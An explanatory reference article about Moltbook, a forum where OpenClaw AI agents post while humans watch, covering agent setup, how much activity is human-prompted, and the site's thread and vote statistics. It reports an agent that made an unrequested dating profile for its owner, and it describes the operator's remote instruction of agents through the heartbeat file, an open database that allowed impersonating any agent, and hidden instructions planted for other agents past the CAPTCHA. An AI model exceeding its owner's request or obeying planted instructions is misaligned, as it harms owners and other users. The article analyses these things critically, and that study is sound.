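# AI agents among other agents: behaviour, incentives and oversight on platforms where humans mostly watch

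## What is a social platform for AI agents, and how does an agent take part?

A social platform for AI agents is a website where programs post, reply to each other and vote while people watch. The best documented one is Moltbook, a forum laid out like Reddit that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought six weeks later. Moltbook's home page, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), carries the tagline "Humans welcome to observe." Agents start discussions in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. The votes an agent receives add up to its karma.

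An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act without a person prompting each step. An agent with access to a mailbox can open it, find the message that needs an answer, reply to it, and go on to another task, while a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The agent's underlying model is the language model that produces its text, such as a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The agent's owner is the person who sets it up.

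Taking part involves less independence than it may appear to. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat channels and command-line access, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. Their paper, *Agents of Chaos*, rates the agents at about level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of autonomy. The agents could send an email or run a command by themselves, but they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and the owner should take over.

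### When agents dominate a platform

A platform is agent-dominated when agents produce nearly all of the content, other agents wrote most of what an agent reads there, and people can only read. Automated accounts have also posted on human social media for years, but an agent that answers people on Reddit is still using a human site.

A language model's output depends on the text it has just received. On Moltbook, other language models write most of that text, and whatever an agent posts becomes input for the agents that read it. People can only read, so someone who spots a false claim cannot correct it in a reply, as they ordinarily could.

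The laboratory of Shapira and colleagues was close to a social platform for AI agents, but agents did not dominate it. Although they shared chat servers and wrote to one another, people used the same channels, started most of the actions and gave most of the high-level direction.

The definition covers only who may write on the site, so an owner can still dictate a post and have the agent submit it. The Brazilian business magazine Exame explains in *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) that a person can also get around the restriction by setting up a program that uses a language model to pass Moltbook's test for machines.

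### From Smallville to Moltbook

Researchers first let language-model agents interact with one another in the laboratory. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents described in *Generative Agents*. They gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agents spread the invitations and turned up together without a script for either. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) caution against applying such results to a live site, because the designers of a simulation supply goals, memory and a social context to encourage social behaviour. Moltbook's agents, by contrast, come from many owners and also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools, and nobody designs the population.

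Most of them run on OpenClaw, free and open-source agent software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) recounts that Schlicht said publicly that his own OpenClaw agent had built all of Moltbook without human-written code. Within 72 hours the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, though they belonged to far fewer people. It soon had to go offline for repairs because its database was badly secured. Screenshots of agents discussing consciousness, religion and secret languages spread worldwide. Elon Musk took them as a sign of the very early stages of the singularity. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was enthusiastic at first but within days was warning people not to run the software.

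In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a garbled puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person can. Meta bought the site on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Steinberger had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw, the software through which most agents reach Moltbook. Meta therefore runs the forum but has no comparable control over OpenClaw.

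On 1 October 2026 Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, according to Exame, of which only 214,000, or 7.3 percent, had a verified link to a human. Registration is also a poor measure of use, since *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents. Exame's sample of posts suggests that the platform has become narrower and more technical since its viral weeks. In that sample, ten accounts wrote about half of the recent posts, and agent engineering and security had displaced consciousness as topics. The change was sharpest from June onwards, and Exame found no grounds for attributing it to the purchase.

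Other sites have tried other formats. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, a security paper from March 2026, cites 4claw, an imageboard; Moltplace, where agents make pixel art together; LinkClaws, where agents can do business; and two general networks, DiraBook and MoltX. Agents may have stopped using these sites by the autumn. ClawdLab and Beach.Science focus on scientific research. MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, differs most from Moltbook because its agents create profiles and screen matches for people, so people are the subject of the exchange as well as its audience.

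New platforms were still appearing in October 2026. ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) announces The Collectives, a message board for agents billed as an improvement on Moltbook. ClawBeat generates its summaries by machine, so this is weak evidence for anything beyond the launch. Researchers have not measured any of these sites as extensively as Moltbook, and most of what they know about agent-dominated platforms comes from that one forum.

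### How an agent gets there and what it does

The owner first installs OpenClaw on a personal computer or a rented server and chooses an underlying model. The program then runs continuously and connects the model to messaging apps, files, tools and a scheduler. On first launch, it opens a short conversation in which the owner names the agent, gives it a personality and enters some personal details. Set-up can be laborious. The agents used by Shapira and colleagues often got stuck, and the researchers had to install Moltbook access for them by hand.

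The results of that conversation go into a handful of plain-text instruction files that the agent reads and follows. The personality file, SOUL.md, matters most for an agent's character. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes lines from OpenClaw's template for this file, including "be genuinely helpful", "have opinions" and "private things stay private". The owner can rewrite any of the files in OpenClaw's settings. The agent also has permission to edit them, including its own operating instructions.

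| File | What it holds | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Rules, priorities, how to use memory | Owner, starting from OpenClaw's template; the agent can edit it | Owner and agent |
| SOUL.md | Character, tone, limits | Same | Owner and agent |
| IDENTITY.md, USER.md | The agent's name and self-description; facts about the owner | Owner and agent, in the first conversation | Owner and agent |
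| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools and devices | Owner; the agent can edit it | Owner and agent |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for the timed check-in | Owner and agent | Owner and agent |
| MEMORY.md and daily logs | Lasting facts; running notes | Mostly the agent | Owner and agent |
| Moltbook's skill.md, heartbeat.md and rules.md | How to join; what to do on each visit; limits on behaviour | Platform operator | Anyone |

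Two of these files have almost the same name. HEARTBEAT.md sits on the owner's machine, while heartbeat.md sits on Moltbook's server.

Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, point out that the private files are stored where the owner runs the agent and that nobody can access them through Moltbook. A reader of the forum sees a post and perhaps a short profile, but not the instructions behind the post. OpenClaw puts the main files into the model's context (the text the model works from) on every turn, so if the model runs on a company's servers, that company receives their contents too.

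To sign an agent up to Moltbook, its owner points it to the site's skill, an installable file of instructions for using a service. The agent registers with a single request that requires no prior credentials. It receives an access key and a link that lets the owner claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. Many registered agents are evidently never claimed, which explains the gap between Moltbook's two totals.

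Zerhoudi and colleagues document that the skill also has the agent add an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md. Under this entry, the agent fetches heartbeat.md from Moltbook, follows it, and notes the time whenever 30 minutes have passed since its last Moltbook check. An owner who installs the skill once therefore gives the platform operator an ongoing way to instruct the agent. The operator can change the text on its server, as it did several times in the first weeks, and agents will pick up the new version on their next visit without their owners doing anything.

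A timer called the heartbeat starts this process. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins, and the owner can change it. At each heartbeat, OpenClaw prompts the model to work through HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed all-clear message, which OpenClaw discards without notifying the owner. If the Moltbook entry is due, the agent fetches the platform's checklist and starts working through it.

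Sources differ on how often agents visit. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* gives an interval of about four hours, while Zerhoudi and colleagues and Exame report 30 minutes. These are intended intervals, and actual ones vary. Shapira and colleagues saw scheduled tasks frequently fail to start, while Exame found accounts posting about every three minutes, much faster than the routine Moltbook recommends.

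On a typical visit, the agent checks its notifications, answers comments, reads the feed and votes. To publish something, it sends Moltbook a title, a text and the name of a submolt. The underlying model writes all three from what is in its context: the owner's files, the platform's checklist and the posts it has just read. The agent may have to solve the reverse CAPTCHA before Moltbook publishes the post. The heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so posts by strangers can enter the same conversation as the owner's requests.

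The agent has to write down anything it will need to remember from the visit. OpenClaw stores memory in text files, with daily logs for running notes and MEMORY.md for facts worth keeping. It has a tool for searching these files. Before OpenClaw compresses a long session, it prompts the agent to save anything important.

An agent's files outlast any session, so Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far when they write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions. Their claim may still be close to what happens in practice. Shapira and colleagues found continuity between sessions fairly unreliable. One of their agents, Ash, spent part of a night in a group channel sorting out a researcher's missing emails. When the same researcher mentioned this in a private channel about eight hours later, Ash found no record of it and needed the transcript. On Moltbook, the entry in HEARTBEAT.md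 requires the agent to save only the time of its last check, so an agent can return every half hour with no note of whom it met.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People who discuss these agents use the word "objective" for different things, and much of the disagreement about Moltbook comes from mixing them up.

A written objective is a goal stated in an agent's instruction files or prompts. An agent's written objectives often come from several people. If the owner leaves the SOUL.md template unchanged, the agent's aims come from OpenClaw's developers. Moltbook's instructions add that the agent should "be the friend who shows up", and any other skill can add goals from a third party. The agent can also edit its files, so it may have written some of the objectives itself.

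A learned tendency comes from the underlying model's training and is not written in any file. A model may lean towards agreement, caution or a certain style whatever SOUL.md contains. Shapira and colleagues distinguish what the model's developer shapes through training from what the owner shapes through files and permissions, but group both under the agent's "values". Keeping them separate is better for working out what steers an agent. An owner can change a sentence in a file in a minute and see what happens, whereas the only quick way to change a learned tendency is to switch to another model.

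An owner's purpose in running an agent may be to publicize a product, gather research material, or have fun, and the owner need not write it down. The agent can post for weeks without a command and still, as Exame stresses, keep to the topics and goals the owner chose.

Some statements that seem to conflict are compatible once these meanings are separated. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes taking part as "discretionary social activity" and compares the agents to software developers who visit a help forum alongside their jobs. Zerhoudi and colleagues see no motive for participation, only a model following the text in its context. The word "discretionary" fits the owner, who was free to choose whether to install the skill, better than it fits the agent, whose written objective includes the visits once the entry is in HEARTBEAT.md.

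A single case can also fit one meaning and not another. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said in press reports of February 2026 that he had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connect it to platforms such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had made him a dating profile on MoltMatch and was screening possible partners, which he had never explicitly asked for. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically. An agent could do this because a skill included an instruction to do it, or because the model took an open-ended request further than its owner meant, and the profile would look the same either way.

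## How much of the activity is the agents' own doing?

A post on Moltbook may come from an agent that nobody has prompted for days or from a person who typed every word. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that people wrote some of the content, AI wrote some, and some was in between, with an AI writing the post after a person had suggested the topic.

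Even an agent that nobody prompts works from files that people wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore compares a Moltbook agent to "a programmable persona" and denies that it is an independent actor. The comparison suits an agent with a detailed personality file better than one running on OpenClaw's unchanged template, whose owner may have chosen little more than its name. Researchers who try to measure autonomy on Moltbook mostly ask the narrower question of whether a person prompted the agent to post or it posted on its own schedule.

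### How people act through agents

People can most easily steer an agent by telling it what to post. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes screenshots in which an X user directs a bot to announce a plan to "overthrow humanity". A software engineer quoted there guaranteed that most of the top posts were written by people pretending to be AI, a claim The Daily Dot rightly calls unverifiable. The AI researcher Dhruv Batra told Fortune (2026) that it was unclear how much prompting was behind specific posts.

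A person can also post without using a language model. Moltbook accepts posts as ordinary web requests that carry the account's access key, so someone can send them with a short script or by typing the command. In early February, Wired reporter Reece Rogers joined the site by copying the commands that Moltbook gives to agents, and posted as an agent.

In Moltbook's first days, an intruder could also use other people's agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what its holder can do, but Moltbook had not set those restrictions. Anyone could therefore read the access keys of all registered agents and post as any of them. The researchers could also change the text of a live post, even after Moltbook's first repairs. Moltbook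 closed the last of the holes about three hours after Wiz first contacted it on 31 January.

Posts from before the repair may therefore contain words that neither the agent nor its owner wrote. iAfrica's *AI Experts Don’t Think OpenClaw Is All That Exciting* quotes Ian Ahl of Permiso Security as saying that "you could grab any token you wanted and pretend to be another agent". The article also reports that security researchers traced the agents' apparent angst to likely human intervention. An open database makes such intervention possible, but Wiz did not report how often anyone had used it to impersonate an agent.

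Mass registration inflates the number of agents. Moltbook did not limit the rate of sign-ups, so a simple loop could register millions of them. Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents in the database and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, and concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots."

The count alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because an average of 88 agents per owner can arise when a few people register very large batches and most owners run a single agent. Many registered agents also never posted. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia put the active agents at about 12 percent of those registered, but that figure is too high because it divides the agents active over eight months by the number registered in the first weeks. Of the 2.92 million agents registered by October, about 6 percent were active.

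The ratio of agents to owners looks quite different among agents that did post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) counted 55,932 agents that posted or commented in the first two weeks and 18,651 owner accounts, or about three agents per owner. Some fleets were still active. In the first part of that period, 31 percent of agents had names that differed from at least two others only by a number or a common ending, and the largest such group had 167 members. Similar names do not prove a common owner, particularly when the shared name is as generic as "Gpt". But Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* confirms that one person can control and coordinate many agents with little effort.

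Moltbook's reverse CAPTCHA is a lobster-themed maths problem with a short time limit. It stops people who type posts by hand, but not scripts that pass the problem to a language model. *When Agents Talk* documents people who bypassed the verification to run high-volume spam campaigns and to plant hidden instructions for other agents. The puzzle also offers no protection against direct prompting, because an agent can solve it just as easily when its owner has dictated the post.

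### Li's timing test

Li tried to separate human from autonomous activity using only the timing of agents' posts. Li assumed a heartbeat interval of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. A person can step in at any moment, which makes the intervals less even.

The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Four gaps of four hours each give a CoV of 0. Three gaps of one hour and one of thirteen have the same mean but a CoV of 1.3. Because the CoV is a ratio, Li can use it to compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

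Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days, up to 10 February, and calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between posts for every agent with at least five posts. Li excluded gaps of less than a second, which probably came from duplicate submissions, and comments, because an agent may comment in reaction to others at any time. This left 9,838 agents, or 17.6 percent of the total. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. By this measure, 15.3 percent of the agents were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and 29.9 percent were too ambiguous to classify.

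The trouble begins with what an agent does when it wakes. By Li's own account, it looks at the site and decides whether to post. Suppose that it posts at each heartbeat with probability p, whatever it did the time before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then follows a geometric distribution, with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

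CoV = √(1 − p)

The CoV does not depend on the length of the heartbeat. It falls below 0.5 only if p exceeds 0.75, so an agent has to post on more than three visits out of four to count as autonomous. An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth has a CoV of 0.95. Both fall in the ambiguous group even though no person has intervened. This calculation and the values in the table are this reference's own, not Li's.

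| What is posting, with no person stepping in | CoV | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that posts at every heartbeat | 0 | Autonomous |
| A script that sends its owner's advertisement every hour | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| An agent that posts at a tenth of its heartbeats | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| An agent that posts every 4 hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
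| An agent with ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours | 1.5 | Human-influenced |

Random skipping alone cannot raise an agent's long-run CoV above 1.0, so it does not explain Li's largest group. Two events during the study period could explain it. The heartbeat interval changed on 5 February, so an agent that kept perfectly to both the old and new schedules would have a mixture of long and short gaps. The fifth row illustrates this with the two intervals that sources report for Moltbook, one of four hours and one of 30 minutes. The site also went offline for about two days, which left a long gap in the record of every agent that posted before and after the shutdown. Li's procedure removes very short gaps but has no step to remove this long one.

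Ordinary faults also make agents' visits less regular. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that its researchers ran on Moltbook, scheduled to visit every 20 minutes for a week. Each agent made about 400 of its 504 scheduled visits, and the researchers had to restart some sessions by hand when a server ran short of resources or the agents reached Moltbook's limits. Agents whose owners monitor them less closely presumably visit less regularly.

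The second row of the table shows the opposite error. If a person writes every word of an advertisement and uses a timer to post it, the account will look fully autonomous. A low CoV is evidence of a timer, but a script can use a timer as easily as an agent can.

Li's percentages also depend on the period chosen. The autonomous share was 15.3 percent over the full fourteen days, but 47.9 percent for 3–6 February and 39.3 percent for 7–10 February, after the site came back. A longer period gives each agent more time to produce one irregular gap between posts. In the first version, dated 7 February, Li required only three posts per agent, included comment times, and classified 26.5 percent of agents as autonomous and 36.8 percent as human-influenced. In the version five days later, the human-influenced group was 50 percent larger.

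In the first version, agents with irregular timing also more often belonged to X accounts with no followers and more often posted promotional text, which Li presented as validation of the timing test. In the revised study, neither the ownership signals nor the content signals correlated with timing, and Li now takes this to mean that the three measure different aspects of human involvement. That may be so, but Li had used the agreement as evidence for the test, so losing it should weaken the case for the test. Some support remains in a separate analysis that grouped posts by meaning, where irregular posters dominated several clusters of repetitive spam. One cluster was 118 identical posts headed "Karma for Karma", which a script could have produced as easily as a person.

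### The shutdown

Without the other signals, Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account. When it returned on 3 February, every agent's access key had been cancelled, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the timing test therefore detects a real difference.

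Both percentages come from the first version of the study. The revised figure for all agents is 54.8 percent, but Li gives no revised figure for the early returners. The result may also be partly circular, because an agent that posted before the shutdown and came back within hours has a gap of about two days in its record, which by itself can make it count as irregular.

An early return is also weak evidence of who writes the posts. Since every key had been cancelled, each agent needed its owner's help to return, and the first back were those whose owners noticed quickly. An attentive owner may still leave the agent to post by itself. Li's account is also inconsistent here, because Li elsewhere explains the high autonomous share after the restart by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did.

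Li's dates for the shutdown are also inconsistent. The timestamps put its start at 17:35 UTC on 31 January, which makes it nearly 68 hours long, not 44. It would have lasted 44 hours if it began at the same time on 1 February, the date in Li's introduction, but then Li's "before" period ends a day too early. Li also counts 101 comments from accounts on the site on 2 February, when it was supposedly offline whichever start date is right.

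### Where the viral stories came from

Li examined six kinds of content that Moltbook had become famous for through screenshots. For each, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post or comment containing them, and checked how regularly its author posted. Li also compared how common the content was before the shutdown and after the restart. Li labelled the content "likely human-seeded" if the author posted irregularly or if the content's share fell by more than half.

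| Story | First author's timing | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans and moulting | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Manifestos against humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Likely human-seeded |
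| "My human" as a name for the owner | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first authors had posted enough for the timing test, and few agents of any kind passed it. Even if autonomy had nothing to do with the stories, four agents drawn at random from the 9,838 would include no autonomous one about 51 percent of the time (0.847 to the fourth power, again this reference's own calculation).

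The fall after the restart was also not limited to themes that people had prompted. The phrase "my human", which Li traces to Moltbook's own instruction file, fell more steeply than three of the four stories that Li attributes to people. The novelty was wearing off, and the mix of posts had changed, with promotional content rising from 20.1 to 28.0 percent and casual social posts declining by more than half. These changes could have caused any of the early themes to decline without anyone withdrawing a prompt.

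Li also finds signs of human composition in the texts. The first consciousness post discusses error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and the founding post of Crustafarianism offers 63 seats for prophets. Language models can easily write both learned comparisons and deliberate absurdities, so the style is weak evidence of human authorship. The keywords are also broad, so a search for "awareness" or "existence" will catch many posts that have nothing to do with machine consciousness, and the earliest match may not be the post that others copied.

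Stewart's evidence about secret communication is more direct because he looked at the owners. ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026) reports that he examined the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. One of the agents had advertised an app made by its own owner. The commercial motive makes those two posts poor evidence that agents wanted privacy from humans, as many people had concluded. It does not prove that the owners dictated them, since a line about the product in an agent's files would have been enough to prompt such a post.

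### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li's best evidence of human control comes from comments, which the timing test leaves out. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32.4 percent of the comments Li collected for the period up to 5 February (131,399 of 405,707). Of their dated comments, 99.8 percent appeared on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. They usually commented on new posts with few votes, on average about 12 minutes after the post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

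Independent agents would hardly coordinate so closely by chance, so a shared script is the most likely explanation. It is less clear who ran it. Li attributes the four accounts to a single human controller in one passage, but later finds their comments more varied than those of ordinary agents and says there may have been several operators. In the days after the burst, the accounts' share of the collected comments fell to 0.5 percent.

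The 32 percent describes Li's collection. The whole site received 3.86 million comments in the fourteen days, and the four accounts wrote about 3.4 percent of them. Another 174,282 comments in the full collection, or 39 percent, have no author's name, so nobody can trace them to an agent, let alone to a person. Posting volume alone doesn't show who wrote the posts either. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, roughly one every three and a half minutes. The study treats this as a sign of substantial automation but did not check whether the accounts it covered were non-human.

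### Does human influence fade in a thread?

If people start many of the conversations, it matters how long their influence lasts. Li studied 267 threads in which at least one reply had itself received a reply, and compared those started by agents that posted at irregular times with those started by agents that posted at regular times. In threads started by irregular posters, the opening post averaged 119 words, the first layer of replies 65 and the second layer 16. In threads started by regular posters, the averages were 67, 68 and 38.

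Li fitted an exponential decay curve to each series. The half-life was 0.58 reply layers for the human-seeded threads and 0.72 for the autonomous ones. Li takes this to show that the human contribution fades quickly as agents talk to one another, and that the two kinds of thread become more alike.

Length is a weak measure of influence, because a reply of any length can accept or ignore what a post says. Comments tend to be shorter than posts anyway, so length can drop more in threads that start with a longer post. The two series also do not converge. They almost meet in the first layer but differ by more than a factor of two in the second. An exponential curve fits the autonomous threads badly, since their length did not fall at the first reply. Li may be right that agents soon lose track of what a person contributed, but word counts cannot show it.

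### Can anyone tell from outside?

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how manipulation spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. Li quotes the institute's conclusion that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or AI were behind the activity, but argues that this is a difficulty the right signals can overcome.

The institute has the better argument about any single post. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) explains that when an agent writes a post by itself, its owner could have privately requested the same topic, style and timing, and the result would look identical. Since outsiders cannot see private instructions, they cannot rule them out from anything visible in the post. This is true on every platform where owners can instruct agents privately, and better analysis of the text will not change it.

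*Behind the Prompt* says partial evidence is available in two situations. An agent that responds to an event faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction probably acted without one, although its owner may have told it in advance to respond to such events. Groups of agents can also differ as a whole even when their individual posts do not. For instance, if verified accounts behaved differently from unverified ones, that could reflect a difference in how people run them.

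Li's test, which is this second kind of evidence, shows that most of the agents that posted often in the first two weeks did not keep to a steady timetable. It does not show that people prompted 54.8 percent of them or that only 15.3 percent acted alone, because skipped heartbeats, a changed interval and a two-day outage produce the same irregularity as human prompting. The argument that people were involved in some of the famous posts rests on Stewart's tracing of their owners, and the argument for mass manipulation rests on the coordinated comments. Neither measures how much of the activity across the whole platform involved people.

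The ambiguity makes it equally hard to claim that Moltbook's posts are spontaneous. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity is prompted and how much is autonomous, and its network analysis avoids claims about who or what was behind the accounts. Li acknowledges that the timing test has never been tried on posts whose origin was known, and proposes experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. On the live site, the evidence needed to settle a particular case is usually the record, on the owner's machine, of what the owner typed before the agent posted.

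## What do agents do when they mostly meet other agents?

Moltbook has far fewer active agents than at launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed the site from its creation to 6 October 2026 and collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents. In the busiest week, about 124,000 agents posted or commented. The weekly number has since fallen more than tenfold, and only a few tens of agents now become active for the first time each day. The site still receives roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day.

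About half of the collected comments came from spam bots that flooded a small number of posts. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 such posts, less than 1 percent of the total, by looking for repeated text and discussions written by very few accounts, and excluded them from their analysis. Moltbook itself also deleted spam. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* compares collections from 9 and 16 February and finds that 57,093 posts disappeared between those dates, most of them cryptocurrency spam. Two studies of the same days can therefore describe different sets of posts.

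Commenting fell faster than posting. In the same comparison, posts from the first eleven days averaged 31.7 comments. The average fell to 8.3 for 7–9 February and 1.7 for the week after, when more than half of the posts had no comments. The shorter time that the newest posts had to collect comments explains little of this fall, because De Marzo and colleagues found that about 98 percent of the comments a post receives in three days arrive in the first 24 hours. Part of the fall probably reflects the end of scripted commenting, since the first period includes 5 February, when the four flooding accounts that Ning Li identified were active.

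Most accounts were also active only briefly. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for 40 days and found that 92.7 percent of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped more than two days before the period ended. *Let There Be Claws* puts the median time between an account's first and last observed action at two and a half minutes, though its data leave out replies to comments. An account that is active for a few minutes has little chance to meet the same agent twice.

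### Familiar curves

Most posts on Moltbook attract few comments and a handful attract thousands, a pattern called a heavy tail. De Marzo and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.22 to posts with at least 100 comments, so the number of posts with n comments is proportional to n^−2.22. Under this fit, posts with over 1,000 comments are about one-seventeenth as common as posts with over 100 (10^−1.22). On Reddit, where the exponent is between 1.7 and 1.9, they are between one-fifth and one-eighth as common, so very long discussions are somewhat rarer on Moltbook. These ratios are approximate because a lognormal curve fits the full eight months of data better than a power law.

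A few agents also do most of the writing. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 100 largest submolts up to 18 February and found that the most active 1 percent of agents had written 76 percent of the posts and comments there.

Attention to a post fades in a familiar way too. De Marzo and colleagues measured how much the number of comments N grows, on average, in each half hour of a post's life:

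γ(t) = average of N(t) / N(t − 30 minutes), minus 1

A post that goes from 10 comments to 11 in half an hour has a growth of 0.1. On Moltbook this growth falls roughly as t^−1.23, so growth at ten hours is about one-seventeenth of growth at one hour. De Marzo and colleagues round the exponent to 1, which would give one-tenth instead. They note that attention on Twitter also decays as 1/t. They found the same decline for posts from each of the seven months they sampled.

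They suggest from these similarities that groups of agents may behave in complex ways, as human groups do. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, is more cautious about what such curves can show. Holtz found that in the first three and a half days, an average of fewer than three replies separated any two agents in the main network. But short paths and heavy tails also arise in networks where nobody socialises. A feed that promotes popular posts and pushes old ones down can produce the heavy tail and the fading attention, even if each agent answers whatever it sees first and never meets the author again.

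### More comments, fewer upvotes

The clearest difference from Reddit is that upvotes grow more slowly than comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that a post's average upvotes grow in proportion to n^0.79, where n is the number of comments, so a post with ten times as many comments gets about 6.2 times as many upvotes on average. On Reddit the exponent is about 1, so the same post would get about ten times as many.

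They tested four possible causes, and none of them accounts for the gap.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large discussions attract more downvotes | Include downvotes in the count | Exponent still 0.79; downvotes are 0.31% of votes |
| Agents vote for well-known authors | Compare authors of similar standing on the site | Exponent between 0.67 and 0.91 in every group |
| Votes stop arriving before comments do | Compare posts at the same age | Exponent between 0.66 and 0.68 from 2 to 72 hours |
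| Large discussions are arguments, which draw replies but little approval | Compare agreeable discussions with the rest | Exponent 0.75 for agreeable ones, 0.81 for the rest |

The last result is the reverse of what the explanation requires, since the agreeable discussions show the larger shortfall.

Zerhoudi and colleagues offer another explanation. The checklist that agents follow on each visit included commenting, but upvoting did not become an explicit step until about 1 March. This could explain why agents cast few votes, but not the exponent. As De Marzo and colleagues point out, a general reluctance to vote would lower the count by the same proportion for discussions of every size and leave the exponent at 1.

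None of the four tests covers repeat commenters. An agent can comment on a post many times but, if Moltbook's votes work like Reddit's, can upvote it only once. If repeat comments make up a larger share of large discussions than of small ones, comments will grow faster than votes as discussions get larger. Repeat commenting is common enough to matter. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 58,747 threads, about 11 percent of those with any comments, in which a single agent other than the post's author had written at least five comments.

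### Wide threads and absent authors

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6 percent of Moltbook threads with at least one comment are flat, meaning that every comment answers the post and none answers another comment. The median thread had only two commenters. De Marzo and colleagues report that 13.2 percent are flat, but their figure covers only discussions with 25 to 99 comments.

Even if agents rarely answer each other's comments, most large discussions will contain at least one such reply, while most very short threads will be flat, with no comment answering another. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 19,580 replies to comments and 496,921 comments in the site's first week, a ratio of about 4 percent. If each comment after the first has a 5 percent chance of answering another comment, a thread with two comments has a 95 percent chance of being flat.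 That chance falls to 29 percent with 25 comments (0.95 to the 24th power) and 8 percent with 50.

Even large threads contain only short exchanges. In the discussions De Marzo and colleagues examined, the longest chain of replies had a median length of three and rarely exceeded seven, almost regardless of the number of comments. Holtz found no chain longer than five in the first days, whereas Reddit discussions commonly reach ten or more.

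One of the curves that match Reddit's comes from this flatness. De Marzo and colleagues divided each thread's depth and its width (the largest number of comments at any one level) by √n, where n is the number of comments in the thread. They found that the two adjusted measures are inversely related, as they are on Reddit and Twitter. If every thread were three levels deep and had nearly all of its comments on the first level, its adjusted depth would be 3/√n and its adjusted width about √n, so their product would always be about 3. The inverse relationship would therefore appear even though exchanges got no longer as threads grew.

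Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 percent of post authors on Moltbook never commented under their own post. Authors are often absent on Reddit too, but they still take part in 30 to 40 percent of their threads. The Moltbook figure is probably somewhat too high, because authors usually join in by answering a comment and the crawler missed some of these nested replies. Moltbook's checklist also had no step for attending to comments on an agent's own posts until about 1 March, near the end of the study.

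### How often agents answer each other

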